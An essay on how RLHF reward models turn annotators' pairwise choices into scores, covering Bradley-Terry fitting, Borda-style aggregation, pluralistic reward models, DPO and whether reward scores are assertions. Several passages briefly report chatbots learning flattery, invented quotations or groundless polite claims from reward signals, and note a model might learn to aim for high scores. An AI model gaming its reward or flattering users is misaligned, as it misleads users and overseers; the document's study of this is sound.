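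Asking people for their reasons can also mislead. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts. In four trials each, the researchers secretly swapped the chosen text for the rejected one, and 39 people appeared to miss all four swaps. Some then gave reasons that fitted the text they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice or offered only vague praise. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness, though some participants may have noticed one and kept quiet.

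A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of what led to a click, but it can still create a commitment. If an annotator clicked A and a supervisor's mistake leads her to defend B, she then owes the supervisor either a further defence of B or a retraction.

Challenging her reason would test her attitude better. Suppose she says that A is right because the story's ending depends on a coincidence, and the supervisor shows her an earlier passage that prepares for it. If she reconsiders, she probably chose A at least partly for that reason. If she keeps A and gives a new reason after every challenge, the reasons probably had little to do with her choice.

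She would also need a way to correct the label afterwards, and *Aligning to Illusions* notes that standard RLHF pipelines have none. So she could admit to her supervisor that she was wrong about the ending and take back her verdict, but the reward model would still be trained on her click on A.

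## What a reward score says, and whose judgment it carries

A reward model might give answer A a score of 1.3, though no annotator wrote that number. The developer gets it by fitting a formula to thousands of clicks. The meaning of A's score therefore depends on the formula and on how the developer combined the clicks of annotators who disagreed.

### From choices to scores

Most conventional reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In Lambert's derivation, each answer has a strength *p*, which is a positive number, and an answer's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength:

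P(A beats B) = *p*(A) ÷ (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, annotators should choose A three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so developers write each strength as e^*r*, where *r* is the score and can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

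The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals one half when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is about 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when A's score is one point higher and 1.31 when it is one point lower.

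The formula also works in reverse. If 73% of annotators choose A, the difference between the scores is log(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1.

### A scale without a zero

Scores of 1 for A and 0 for B fit that result, but so do 101 and 100, or −4 and −5. The data determine only the difference. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add 100 to the score of every answer to the short-story question, leave the answers to a tax question alone, and still predict the same choices. In practice one network scores every prompt, and its scores for each prompt will fall around some level, but the comparisons do not determine that level.

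A higher score for A therefore supports the claim that A is a better answer to this writer than B. It doesn't support the claim that A is better than an answer to a different question, such as one about tax. There is also no score at which an answer becomes good, so the scores don't tell us whether either answer is good, just as knowing that Ann is ten centimetres taller than Ben doesn't tell us whether either is tall.

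The missing zero does no harm in training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the theoretical result of training a language model on reward scores with the usual penalty for straying from its starting point. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(*k* × score)

where *k* is larger when the developer lets the scores pull the model further. Adding 100 to every score multiplies all these numbers by the same factor, which cancels out because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

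Differences, by contrast, can grow a great deal. If 55% of annotators choose A, its score is only 0.2 higher than B's. But if the chatbot started out equally likely to give either answer and *k* is 10, it will end up giving A about seven times as often as B, even though 45% of annotators chose B.

A developer who wants a zero point has to ask about answers one at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two labels to each answer, recording whether it clears a lower and a higher threshold of quality, which sorts answers roughly into bad, normal and good. However, the researchers produced these labels automatically from existing scores and ratings, and they set the thresholds at fixed percentiles. A "good" answer in their data is one that outscored most of the others, so the label is still a comparison. Somebody who knows what good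 advice looks like would have to set the threshold before the label could show whether A is good enough to send.

### What 73% can mean

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. Those 73 might firmly believe that A is better, and the other 27 that B is. Or all 100 might find the answers close and lean slightly towards A, so that each would choose it about 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model gives A the same one-point lead in both cases.

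The difference matters when we say that "the annotators judged A better". In the divided group, 27 people would reject that statement and could defend B, while nobody in the other group would reject it or insist on it.

The developer could tell the groups apart by asking everyone again. Nobody in the divided group should change their answer, while about 39% of the other group should. Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild assumptions. The time people take to choose can also help, since it gives some information about how strongly they feel.

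Annotators often disagree in the public datasets that record several people's choices. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) calculated that, on average, 84% of annotators sided with the majority on each pair in a set of Reddit post summaries, compared with 74% in HelpSteer2 and 63% in MultiPref. MultiPref had four annotators per pair, and four people choosing by coin toss would average about 69%, so the 63% probably depends partly on how the researchers counted ties. Even so, it is little evidence that the annotators shared a judgment.

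### A ranking that nobody holds

Disagreement among annotators can do more than blur the scores. Suppose the chatbot also produces an answer C, which praises the story as B does but gets the main character's name wrong. The 55% of annotators who value candour rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45%, who want the writer to feel encouraged, rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, and a majority prefers A to either.

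Suppose the developer collects equal numbers of labels on each of the three pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The fitted order, B, A, C, matches no annotator's ranking.

| Comparison | Annotators choosing the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
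| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the direction of the first comparison wrong. It has only one number per answer, so it can't fit all three results and instead matches each answer's total. For example, A's two percentages add up to 110 in both columns. B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C, which outweighs its narrow loss to A.

If the developer had filtered out C for getting the name wrong, A would have come first. The order of A and B in the fitted scores therefore depends on an answer that nobody would want the writer to receive. B's higher score means only that B did better on average against the answers in the sample, not that annotators judged it better than A. Most of them judged A better.

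### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

This is an instance of a general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. In the paper's version, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. If we leave out comparisons of an answer with itself, A scores 55%, B scores 72.5% and C scores 22.5%.

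The proof uses the matching totals in the table. At the best fit, the average win rate the model predicts for each answer equals its actual rate among annotators. An answer's predicted rate rises with its score, so the answer with the higher actual rate must have the higher score.

The theorem assumes that the developer samples all pairs equally often, has unlimited data and can give each answer any score at all. Real training departs from all three assumptions. Halpern and colleagues show in their survey that unequal sampling still produces a Borda-style ranking, but comparisons with frequently sampled answers count for more. Language models often paraphrase the same reply many times, and each paraphrase raises the ranking score of an answer that beats this reply, although nobody's opinion has changed. One remedy gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer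 then has to decide what counts as similar.

The last assumption fails because a reward model has to score every answer with the same parameters, so it can give the lower score to an answer that everyone prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof of this for simple reward models whose scores are weighted sums of an answer's features. In the proof, everyone prefers the same one of two nearly identical answers, but fitting the weights to the other comparisons gives the other answer a higher score. The proof does not show that such reversals happen often. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), no model of this kind can reproduce the Borda count in general. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that reweighting the training penalties can make the scores consistent with both unanimous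 and majority preferences.

Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This is often sensible for a chatbot that serves everyone, though critics usually complain that it rewards blandness. The rule also takes no direct account of how much an answer matters to the people who want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students to pay. The chatbot learns from its users' comparisons to leave the grants out, even though this harms a few pupils far more than it helps the rest. A high score is therefore not an estimate of how much good an answer does on average, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons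 alone.

Borda's rule can also reward people for lying. If the annotators who favour candour understood how the scores worked, they could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 45%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with its original 55%. Annotators seldom know enough about one another's labels to try this. But if they did, the developer could not tell their strategic labels from sincere ones.

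A developer can avoid the Borda count, sometimes without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, and it puts A first, B second and C last. This added step in data processing changes the winner, even though the annotators and their opinions are the same. The final order is exactly what the 55% believe, and the opinions of the other 45% have no effect on it.

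### Whether a pool of annotators can judge as a group

The ranking B, A, C might still be the judgment of the annotators as a group, even though none of them holds it individually. A family may agree on a restaurant that was nobody's first choice, and each member can truthfully say afterwards that "we decided on the Italian place".

Philosophers who study group judgment often begin with a court case. In the version in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. A majority can answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third, even though every judge is consistent. The same thing could happen to three annotators who consider whether the short story is ready:

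| | The ending rests on a coincidence | A magazine would mind a coincidence | The story is unready for this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority rejects this criticism of the story if a developer asks for overall verdicts, but if the developer asks about the two grounds separately and combines the results, it ends up endorsing the criticism. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) recounts Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2002 theorem that no procedure satisfying a few natural conditions can always avoid such inconsistencies.

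Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows a purpose will face this dilemma and must resolve it by imposing "the discipline of reason" on the group's judgments as a whole. Groups that do this can count as subjects with minds of their own. A magazine's editors are a plausible example. If they reject one story for its coincidental ending and accept another with the same fault, a contributor can complain, and the editors can reconsider and correct one of the decisions. They may have to adopt a view that most of them did not hold at first.

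A pool of annotators has none of this. Its members never meet, and they haven't agreed to accept whatever ranking results. No one shows them the fitted scores, so they can't notice that B scores above A, and they couldn't change the result if they objected. If the writer asked why B is better, no one could answer on the pool's behalf. The 45% who like B could give only their own reasons, which the majority would dispute.

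A defender of pooling might reply that the fitting procedure supplies the discipline, since scores always form a consistent order even when majority preferences do not. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model removes this cycle by giving all three answers the same score. But the order is consistent only because scores are numbers. Nobody has weighed the conflicting reasons, and every annotator would reject the resulting three-way tie.

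Some philosophers doubt that even well-organised groups have minds of their own. They point out that members may vote strategically to get control of the group, so the group's apparent attitude may result from their manoeuvring. If these philosophers are right, there is even less reason to think that a pool of annotators makes a judgment as a group.

The developer is a more plausible group. A company has purposes, people who speak for it and the power to revise its decisions. It also decided which answers to compare and whether to take majority votes first, and in the short-story example these decisions determined whether A or B won. It can't attribute the ranking to its annotators as though it had only counted their votes, unless perhaps it gave them representative authority and let them approve the voting rule. It has to answer for the result, as it would for any other poll of annotators,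 even if nobody at the company has compared A and B.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can train a reward model on the share of annotators who chose each answer instead of the majority vote. Fang and colleagues point out that this helps less than one might expect, because an ordinary reward model can represent disagreement only by bringing the two answers' scores closer together. Close scores may therefore mean either that annotators were divided or that the answers are much alike.

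Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. They tested it on comparisons from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained the reward model without information about which question each annotator had answered, then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. In one version of the model, the proportion was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the conflict between the two criteria could be detected without anyone labelling it.

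The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. One of the new models did so 32% of the time when they used its average scores, but only 13% when they used the bottom end of each range. With the bottom end, it was still almost as accurate as the ordinary model at judging helpfulness. Keeping the disagreement therefore helped only once somebody had decided that a reply should score badly if it looked bad from either point of view. The developer makes that decision, not the annotators.

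If each answer has a range of scores that forms a bell curve, we can't tell from comparisons how widely people disagree, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Fang and colleagues use two thresholds mainly to address this problem. Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people think answer A clears the lower one while half think it clears the higher. A's average must then be 1, with a standard deviation of about 1. If 98% thought it cleared the lower threshold, the average would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be about half as large.

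A bell curve has a single peak, so it can't represent two opposed camps of raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models whose score distributions can have several peaks. The models produced distributions with several peaks more often for answers that human raters strongly disagreed about. This is encouraging, although a distribution with two peaks doesn't identify the people in either camp or their reasons.

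Halpern and colleagues (2025) combine several reward models, each of which ranks the answers, and adjust the models' weights until the combined weight of those preferring A to B matches the share of annotators who do. For the short story, one model with a weight of 55% could rank the answers A, B, C and another with a weight of 45% could rank them B, C, A. On real datasets, two to four models were usually enough to match the annotators better than any single model that gives all its support to one answer in each pair. That is a fairly weak baseline, since an ordinary reward model can also express a 55% chance through the gap between its scores.

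These models may not correspond to anyone's views, because different populations can produce the same shares. If half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though everyone now ranks B first or last instead of second. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true mixture from the shares, and aim only to find one that fits them.

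A developer can avoid this problem by recording who made each choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a separate reward function for each annotator, built from a small set of shared ones, and treats the annotators as potential jurors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding how a system should act. With such records, a developer could at least ask an annotator whether a ranking attributed to her reflects her judgment.

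The chatbot still has to say something to the writer. Halpern and colleagues suggest that it could present several views, follow the one that suits the user's stated preference, or pick one at random in proportion to its support. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) advocates choosing the mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. That means always giving A in the first short-story example and giving each answer a third of the time in the circular one. For this writer, presenting several views seems the most honest option. The chatbot could tell her that many readers would object to the ending and that others enjoyed the story anyway, a claim about readers that the labels can support.

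### Training without a separate scorer

Some developers skip the reward model altogether. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, they train the language model on the preference labels themselves. The method relies on the formula for how scores change an answer's probability. If scores determine the new probabilities, one can also work backwards from the probabilities to the scores:

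score = (1 ÷ *k*) × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is hard to calculate because it depends on every answer the model could give. But it is the same for A and B, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the annotators' choices. The developer can ignore the constant only because the scores have no fixed point at which an answer becomes good.

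For example, suppose *k* is 1 and training raises the probability of answer A from 2% to 4% and lowers that of answer B from 4% to 2%. The implied reward difference is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.4, which corresponds to 80% of annotators choosing A.

The implied score measures how far training has moved the model towards an answer, so one answer can have a higher implied score than another and still be less likely. If training raises the probability of answer A from 1% to 2% and leaves answer B at 10%, A has the higher implied score, but the chatbot still gives B five times as often. Anyone who infers the annotators' verdicts from what the chatbot usually says will therefore sometimes get them backwards.

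DPO has the same pooling problems, because it fits the same formula to the same labels. With equal sampling, unlimited data and a language model free to assign any probabilities, the implied scores in the first short-story example would again put B above A. But the ranking is harder to find. With a separate reward model, a developer can read off the scores and compare them with the annotators' labels. After DPO, the developer has to compare the language model's probabilities before and after training, which a user who has only the finished chatbot cannot do.

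There is also less reason to think that any part of the system states the comparison. A chatbot that gives answer A tells the writer that her story isn't ready and why, but not that A is a better reply than B. She would probably never learn that B was an option.

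## Whether a reward model can make a judgment of its own

In the short-story example, the fitted scores ranked B first, then A, then C, which matched no annotator's ranking. If that ranking is anyone's judgment, it could be the reward model's own. Philosophers have written a good deal about whether chatbots can make assertions, but much less about reward models, which produce numbers instead of sentences. The views below come mostly from the debate about chatbots. Applying them to reward models is an inference that the philosophers who hold them might not accept.

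Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs with a descriptive function, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that a language model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, and that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second.

### What a score is for

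An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to match how things are, so that a mismatch counts as a failure. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) reports Butlin and Viebahn's view that basic training may give a model's outputs only the function of being statistically probable, while the right kind of fine-tuning can give them the function of being true or informative. So we should look at what a reward model's training corrects to find out what its scores are for.

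A higher score for A could mean "A is better", "Annotators would choose A", or "Produce more answers like A". The first two are descriptions, and when annotators make mistakes, one can be true and the other false. Suppose a fourth answer, D, criticises a sentence that isn't in the story, and most annotators are in a hurry and choose D over A. Training then penalises a reward model more for scoring A above D than for scoring D above A, which pushes the model towards the annotators' mistake.

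We would correct a pollster the same way. If most readers chose D, a pollster who reports this has made no error, even if D is a bad answer, but a critic who then calls D the better answer is wrong and can't excuse the error by citing a survey. In the earlier example with three answers, the fitted model gave A a 37% chance of beating B, although 55% of annotators chose A. A pollster who had reported 37% would have to withdraw the figure, but a critic who ranked B above A would not have to withdraw her ranking just because most people disagreed with her, since she might still be right.

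This suggests that reward scores are predictions of choices. However, an apprentice editor also learns by having a teacher correct her until their verdicts match, and nobody concludes that she is only predicting what the teacher would say. She learns to judge manuscripts herself, and may one day decide that the teacher was wrong about what makes a good ending. A reward model can depart from a careless label that conflicts with the pattern in the others, but it has much less room to depart from the pattern itself. For example, if annotators regularly overlook invented quotations, the model will learn to give high scores to responses that contain them.

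A device can also get its function from the purpose people keep using it for. Suppose a developer's reward model predicts new labels perfectly, but its chatbot has started inventing quotations. A developer who scraps the reward model because of the invented quotations is treating its scores as claims about quality, while one who checks only whether the scores match the labels is treating them as forecasts. So the same network could have either function, depending on what its owner counts as an error.

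### Scores that describe and direct

The third reading, "Produce more answers like A", is an instruction. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the reward model as "a model of human preferences that acts as a reward function". As a model of preferences, it is like the detective's list in Searle's example, which has to match what happened, but when it acts as a reward function it is more like the shopper's list, which guides what the shopper buys.

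The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that many simple signals both describe the world and direct behavior. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and also sends them there, so they don't have to work out what to do with the information. A map is more flexible, but its user has to combine it with a goal before it can guide her. During training, a reward score resembles the dance, because the algorithm adjusts the chatbot without first checking whether high-scoring answers are worth giving.

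Nicholas Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals Are Meta-Representational* (2014) offers a closer comparison. It discusses brain signals that track the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received. He argues that these signals carry information about whether an earlier estimate was too high or too low, and that they also direct the brain to revise it. Many algorithms for training chatbots compute a similar gap by subtracting a baseline, such as the average score for several answers to the same prompt, from each answer's score. A score on its own is therefore not an instruction to make an answer more likely. If an answer scores 1.3 and the average is 0.8, the difference is +0.5, and training makes that answer more likely. If the average is 1.9, the difference is −0.6, and the same score of 1.3 makes the answer less likely.

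Developers also use reward models without training a model on the scores. They can have a chatbot draft ten answers and show the user only the one with the highest score, or they can remove low-scoring examples from a dataset. The scores are the same as they would be in training. So a score seems to describe either quality or annotators' choices however it is used, and to act as an instruction only when a model learns from it.

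In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner says he thinks reward is better seen as something that shapes a network than as a measure of how good an outcome is. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI system each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The system may therefore end up disposed to put rubbish away without aiming to get the button pressed. Turner concludes that reward does not specify a goal for the system to adopt.

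The chatbot in our example likewise never receives its score as a message. Training strengthens whatever produced answer A, whether that was candour or just a tendency to write at length. This is a good reason to deny that the score is an order addressed to the chatbot, but the score may still describe something. A school's marks can shape a pupil's habits in ways that have little to do with their meaning, and her parents can still learn from them how she is doing. Turner's argument also doesn't rule out that a capable model might work out how its developer scores it and start aiming for high scores.

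### Whether retraining is a sanction or a repair

Butlin and Viebahn require more than a descriptive function, because a thermometer has one too. They also require that others can sanction the source. Williams and Bayne list three conditions for this: the people who deal with the source must keep track of its credibility, the source must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it.

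Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the third condition with a thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its reliability and it responds, but it still seems wrong to say that they are sanctioning it or that its readings are assertions, because nothing is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, before anything could be against its interests.

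By this standard, a reward model is like the thermometer. Developers check its scores against labels left out of its training data and retrain it if it does badly, but the retraining doesn't seem to be a sanction. When a host trusts a guest less because she was wrong about the Prosecco, he gives her a reason to be more careful, but only if she minds losing his trust. Retraining changes a network's parameters directly, as a mechanic adjusts a car's brakes, and a reward model doesn't score more carefully to avoid it. Developers also often freeze the reward model while they train the chatbot, so during that time the reward model's mistakes have no effect on it.

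Williams and Bayne give less weight to the third condition, because young children don't clearly meet it either. Losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense, yet adults correct her when she calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, and she learns from it. Williams and Bayne conclude that the ability to be sanctioned comes in degrees. This is a fair point about children, but a toddler already cares about many things, including what her parents think of her, and their corrections prepare her for a life in which others will hold her to what she says. Nothing similar is true of a reward model, so "repair" is still the better word for correcting it.

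If a reward model's bad scores produce a chatbot that flatters everyone, users may complain or leave. That is a real sanction, but it falls on the company, which gives us a reason to look for the commitment in the company.

### The case that machines assert

Some philosophers think tests like these demand too much. Williams and Bayne quote Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) call current theories of assertion "parochial" and "too anthropocentric". They think theorists have mistaken accidental features of human conversation for essential ones, and they predict that removing those features will yield a notion of assertion that fits machine learning systems. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would have to produce the new theory and show it is better than the old ones, and that Cappelen and Dever do neither.

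A more concrete argument starts from Williams and Bayne's observation that people use chatbots because the answers are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to perform different kinds of speech act. Nobody objects to false sentences in a short story that a user requested, but the same sentences in reply to a factual question count as fabrication. Objecting to fabrication makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts and others do not. When users challenge a chatbot, it can defend its claim, explain its reasons or take the claim back, which are the responses that Marsili's discursive responsibility calls for.

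*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) quotes another argument, from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller. When an airport employee announces a gate change over a loudspeaker, she makes an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, it serves the same purpose, and passengers learn about the gate in the same way. Freiman and Miller ask why only the first should be an assertion. An obvious reply is that the airport vouches for both announcements, so their similarity doesn't show that the computer itself asserts anything.

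One can accept that machines make assertions and still criticize the assertions they make. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that says a meeting is at 3 PM when it has no access to a calendar. The paper treats this as an assertion that presents the chatbot as being in a position to know. It argues that training on human feedback makes such groundless assertions systematic, because the training rewards politeness to the user regardless of whether what the chatbot says is true.

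Little of this case applies to a conventional reward model. Developers keep it because its scores are informative, but it gives the same kind of number to a joke, a sonnet and an answer about tax, and it cannot mark one score as a firm verdict and another as a guess. If the end of the short story were missing from its input, it would still score answer A's criticism of the ending, whereas a careful critic would say she couldn't judge it. It also cannot defend a score in words. There is a stronger case that a judge model is asserting something if it writes out its reasons.

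### Meaning, respect and responsibility

Opponents of machine assertion often argue that models lack the necessary intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words would have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it cannot plausibly have. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that performing speech acts requires understanding other minds, which in turn requires a causal theory of them. Language models cannot have such a theory, it claims, because they cannot learn or understand causal relations.

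Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects that arguments from intention treat one theory of meaning as a requirement for language. If somebody absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" with no intention of telling anyone anything, a passer-by can still read the note as information about the weather. Leighton compares a model's outputs to maps and diagrams, which have no intentions but can be correct or incorrect because of how people use them.

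A reward score of 1.3 gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry formula and from how the developer uses the score, just as the position of a needle on a fuel gauge gets its meaning from the gauge's makers. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about a chatbot's words, it doesn't follow that reward scores are meaningless. But if people supply the meaning of a score, that meaning gives us no reason to think that the reward model means anything by it.

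Almotahari argues that the obstacle is moral rather than psychological. On his account, people who pass on knowledge by giving their word are cooperating. A cooperative speaker is disposed to take her listener's goal properly into account and to act accordingly. He calls this disposition discursive respect. People who benefit from it owe it in return, since otherwise they would be "mooching". Nobody owes a language model such respect, so language models must not have it. They therefore cannot cooperate in the required sense, and so cannot assert.

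An opponent could reverse this argument. If discursive respect is just a disposition to weigh a listener's goals and act on them, a good chatbot seems to have something like it, so either we owe it respect or respect doesn't always have to be returned. Almotahari replies that nothing could play the role of discursive respect without giving its possessor a moral standing that current models lack. The argument therefore depends on a prior conviction about the moral standing of machines, though many people share it.

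A reward model fails Almotahari's test more clearly than a chatbot does. Its scores usually go straight into an algorithm, so it has no conversational partner whose goals it could consider. The annotator never meets the writer, but her conversational partner is the developer, who asked her a question and relies on her to answer it properly.

A simpler argument that a reward model cannot make its own judgments appeals to responsibility. *Authorship and ChatGPT* uses the philosopher William Alston's account of speech acts, on which a speaker takes responsibility for certain conditions and so opens herself to blame. Someone who promises to help paint a house, for instance, takes responsibility for being able to help and for intending to. René van Woudenberg and his co-authors conclude that ChatGPT could not assert anything even if its designers had built it to produce truths, because it still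 could not take responsibility for them. This is very close to Marsili's idea of commitment as a status. On both accounts, producing better scores would not enable a reward model to make commitments.

### Following a rule and matching a pattern

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to make a claim is to take a position in a "space of reasons", where each claim commits the speaker to other claims, rules some out, and may need support. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, uses this account to deny that language models assert. He distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in line with one. Adults who correct a child treat her as committed to what she said and answerable for it. Training on human feedback also involves correction, but according to Sambrotta it only calibrates a model to reproduce statistical patterns. He calls a model's outputs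 "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions without the commitments.

Leighton also draws on Brandom, but he reaches a milder verdict. He distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. Leighton thinks a model that adjusts when a user corrects it is responding to norms, which makes it a genuine participant in linguistic practice. But in his view it doesn't own those norms, because it doesn't treat its output as a commitment for which others can hold it accountable. The two philosophers agree that today's models lack accountability, but disagree about whether a model can take part in linguistic practice without it.

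We can try to challenge a reward model by changing its input. Suppose it gives a low score to answer B, which praises the story. The developer then adds a note to the prompt that points out an early passage preparing the reader for the ending, and B's score goes up. The model has given one score for the prompt without the note and another for the prompt with it. It has not withdrawn the first score, which comes back if the developer removes the note. A critic who changed her mind after learning about the passage would have to explain herself if she went back to her old verdict.

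A frozen reward model is therefore responsive to at most some of the considerations that bear on an answer. Brandom's account requires, among other things, keeping a record of what one has put forward, and the model keeps none. A developer could add a memory that let the system store and revise its earlier scores. Leighton might then count the system as more responsive, but on Sambrotta's view the memory would make no difference unless others could also hold the system to the scores stored there.

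### Speaking for the developer

If a reward model cannot be held responsible for its scores, the company behind it might be. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes the philosopher Philip Nickel, who wrote in 2013 that it is "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for an assertion. Nickel places the responsibility with people or companies, or with nobody. Williams and Bayne retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. When she asks for the flour, her father is the one making the request.

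Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, develop this idea into an account of machines as proxies. When a spokesperson announces that the city council approves funding for a new bus station, she isn't approving it herself, and she may even have voted against it. A machine can similarly perform a proxy assertion for its makers. Green and Michel think it needs objectives to do this, but not conscious intentions. It could have objectives if it represented some state of affairs as one to bring about, and if it were complex enough for us to credit it with concepts and simple inferences, such as from "The marble is in the bowl" to "The marble is not in the cup."

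They also describe signals, which fall short of speech acts. Doorbells and tyre-pressure gauges give signals because somebody designed them to convey information. A signal can be false without anyone having made a false claim. For example, a harmless tree frog born into a poisonous species has the bright colours that mean "toxic", but it hasn't told anybody anything. Reward scores fit this description well. A high score for a bad answer is a misleading signal, and we can call it an error without deciding who asserted what.

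Williams and Bayne raise two objections to the proxy account. The first is that in most conversations with a chatbot, nobody is clearly the principal, the person the proxy speaks for. Green and Michel discuss a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. That department does stand behind the outputs, but only because it has endorsed all of them in advance. The second objection, which comes from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. If the proxy only reads from a script, it is a mere conduit, and the account treats an advanced chatbot like a talking clock. If the proxy is free to interpret what its principal thinks, it makes its own assertions about the principal's beliefs, and then it needs all the capacities the account was supposed to do without.

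The missing principal is less of a problem for a reward model, because one company usually commissions the model, chooses the labels and acts on the scores. But the company doesn't endorse every score in advance, as the police department does its fines. It penalises the chatbot for straying far from its starting point because it expects some of the scores to be wrong. A magazine editor sometimes overrules a first reader, whose "yes" doesn't commit the magazine until the editor accepts the story. Similarly, a score of 1.3 for answer A is not yet an assertion by the company, which commits itself when it does something further, such as advertising that its chatbot gives writers good advice.

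The dilemma applies fully to reward models. Under what Coyne calls extension, a reward model applies the developer's preferences to answers that nobody at the company has read. Nobody wrote a script for those answers, so the model is hardly reading from one. But if we call it a spokesperson that works out what the developer would think, we have to show that it has beliefs about the developer, which is harder than showing that its scores are accurate.

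### A gap that nobody fills

Löhr thinks that proxies cannot account for conversations with more advanced chatbots. A responsibility gap arises when we would normally look for someone to hold responsible but no one is suitable. Philosophers usually discuss such gaps in connection with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Löhr argues that speech creates a special kind of gap, because a speaker owes the truth to the particular person she addresses, and that person is the one who may complain.

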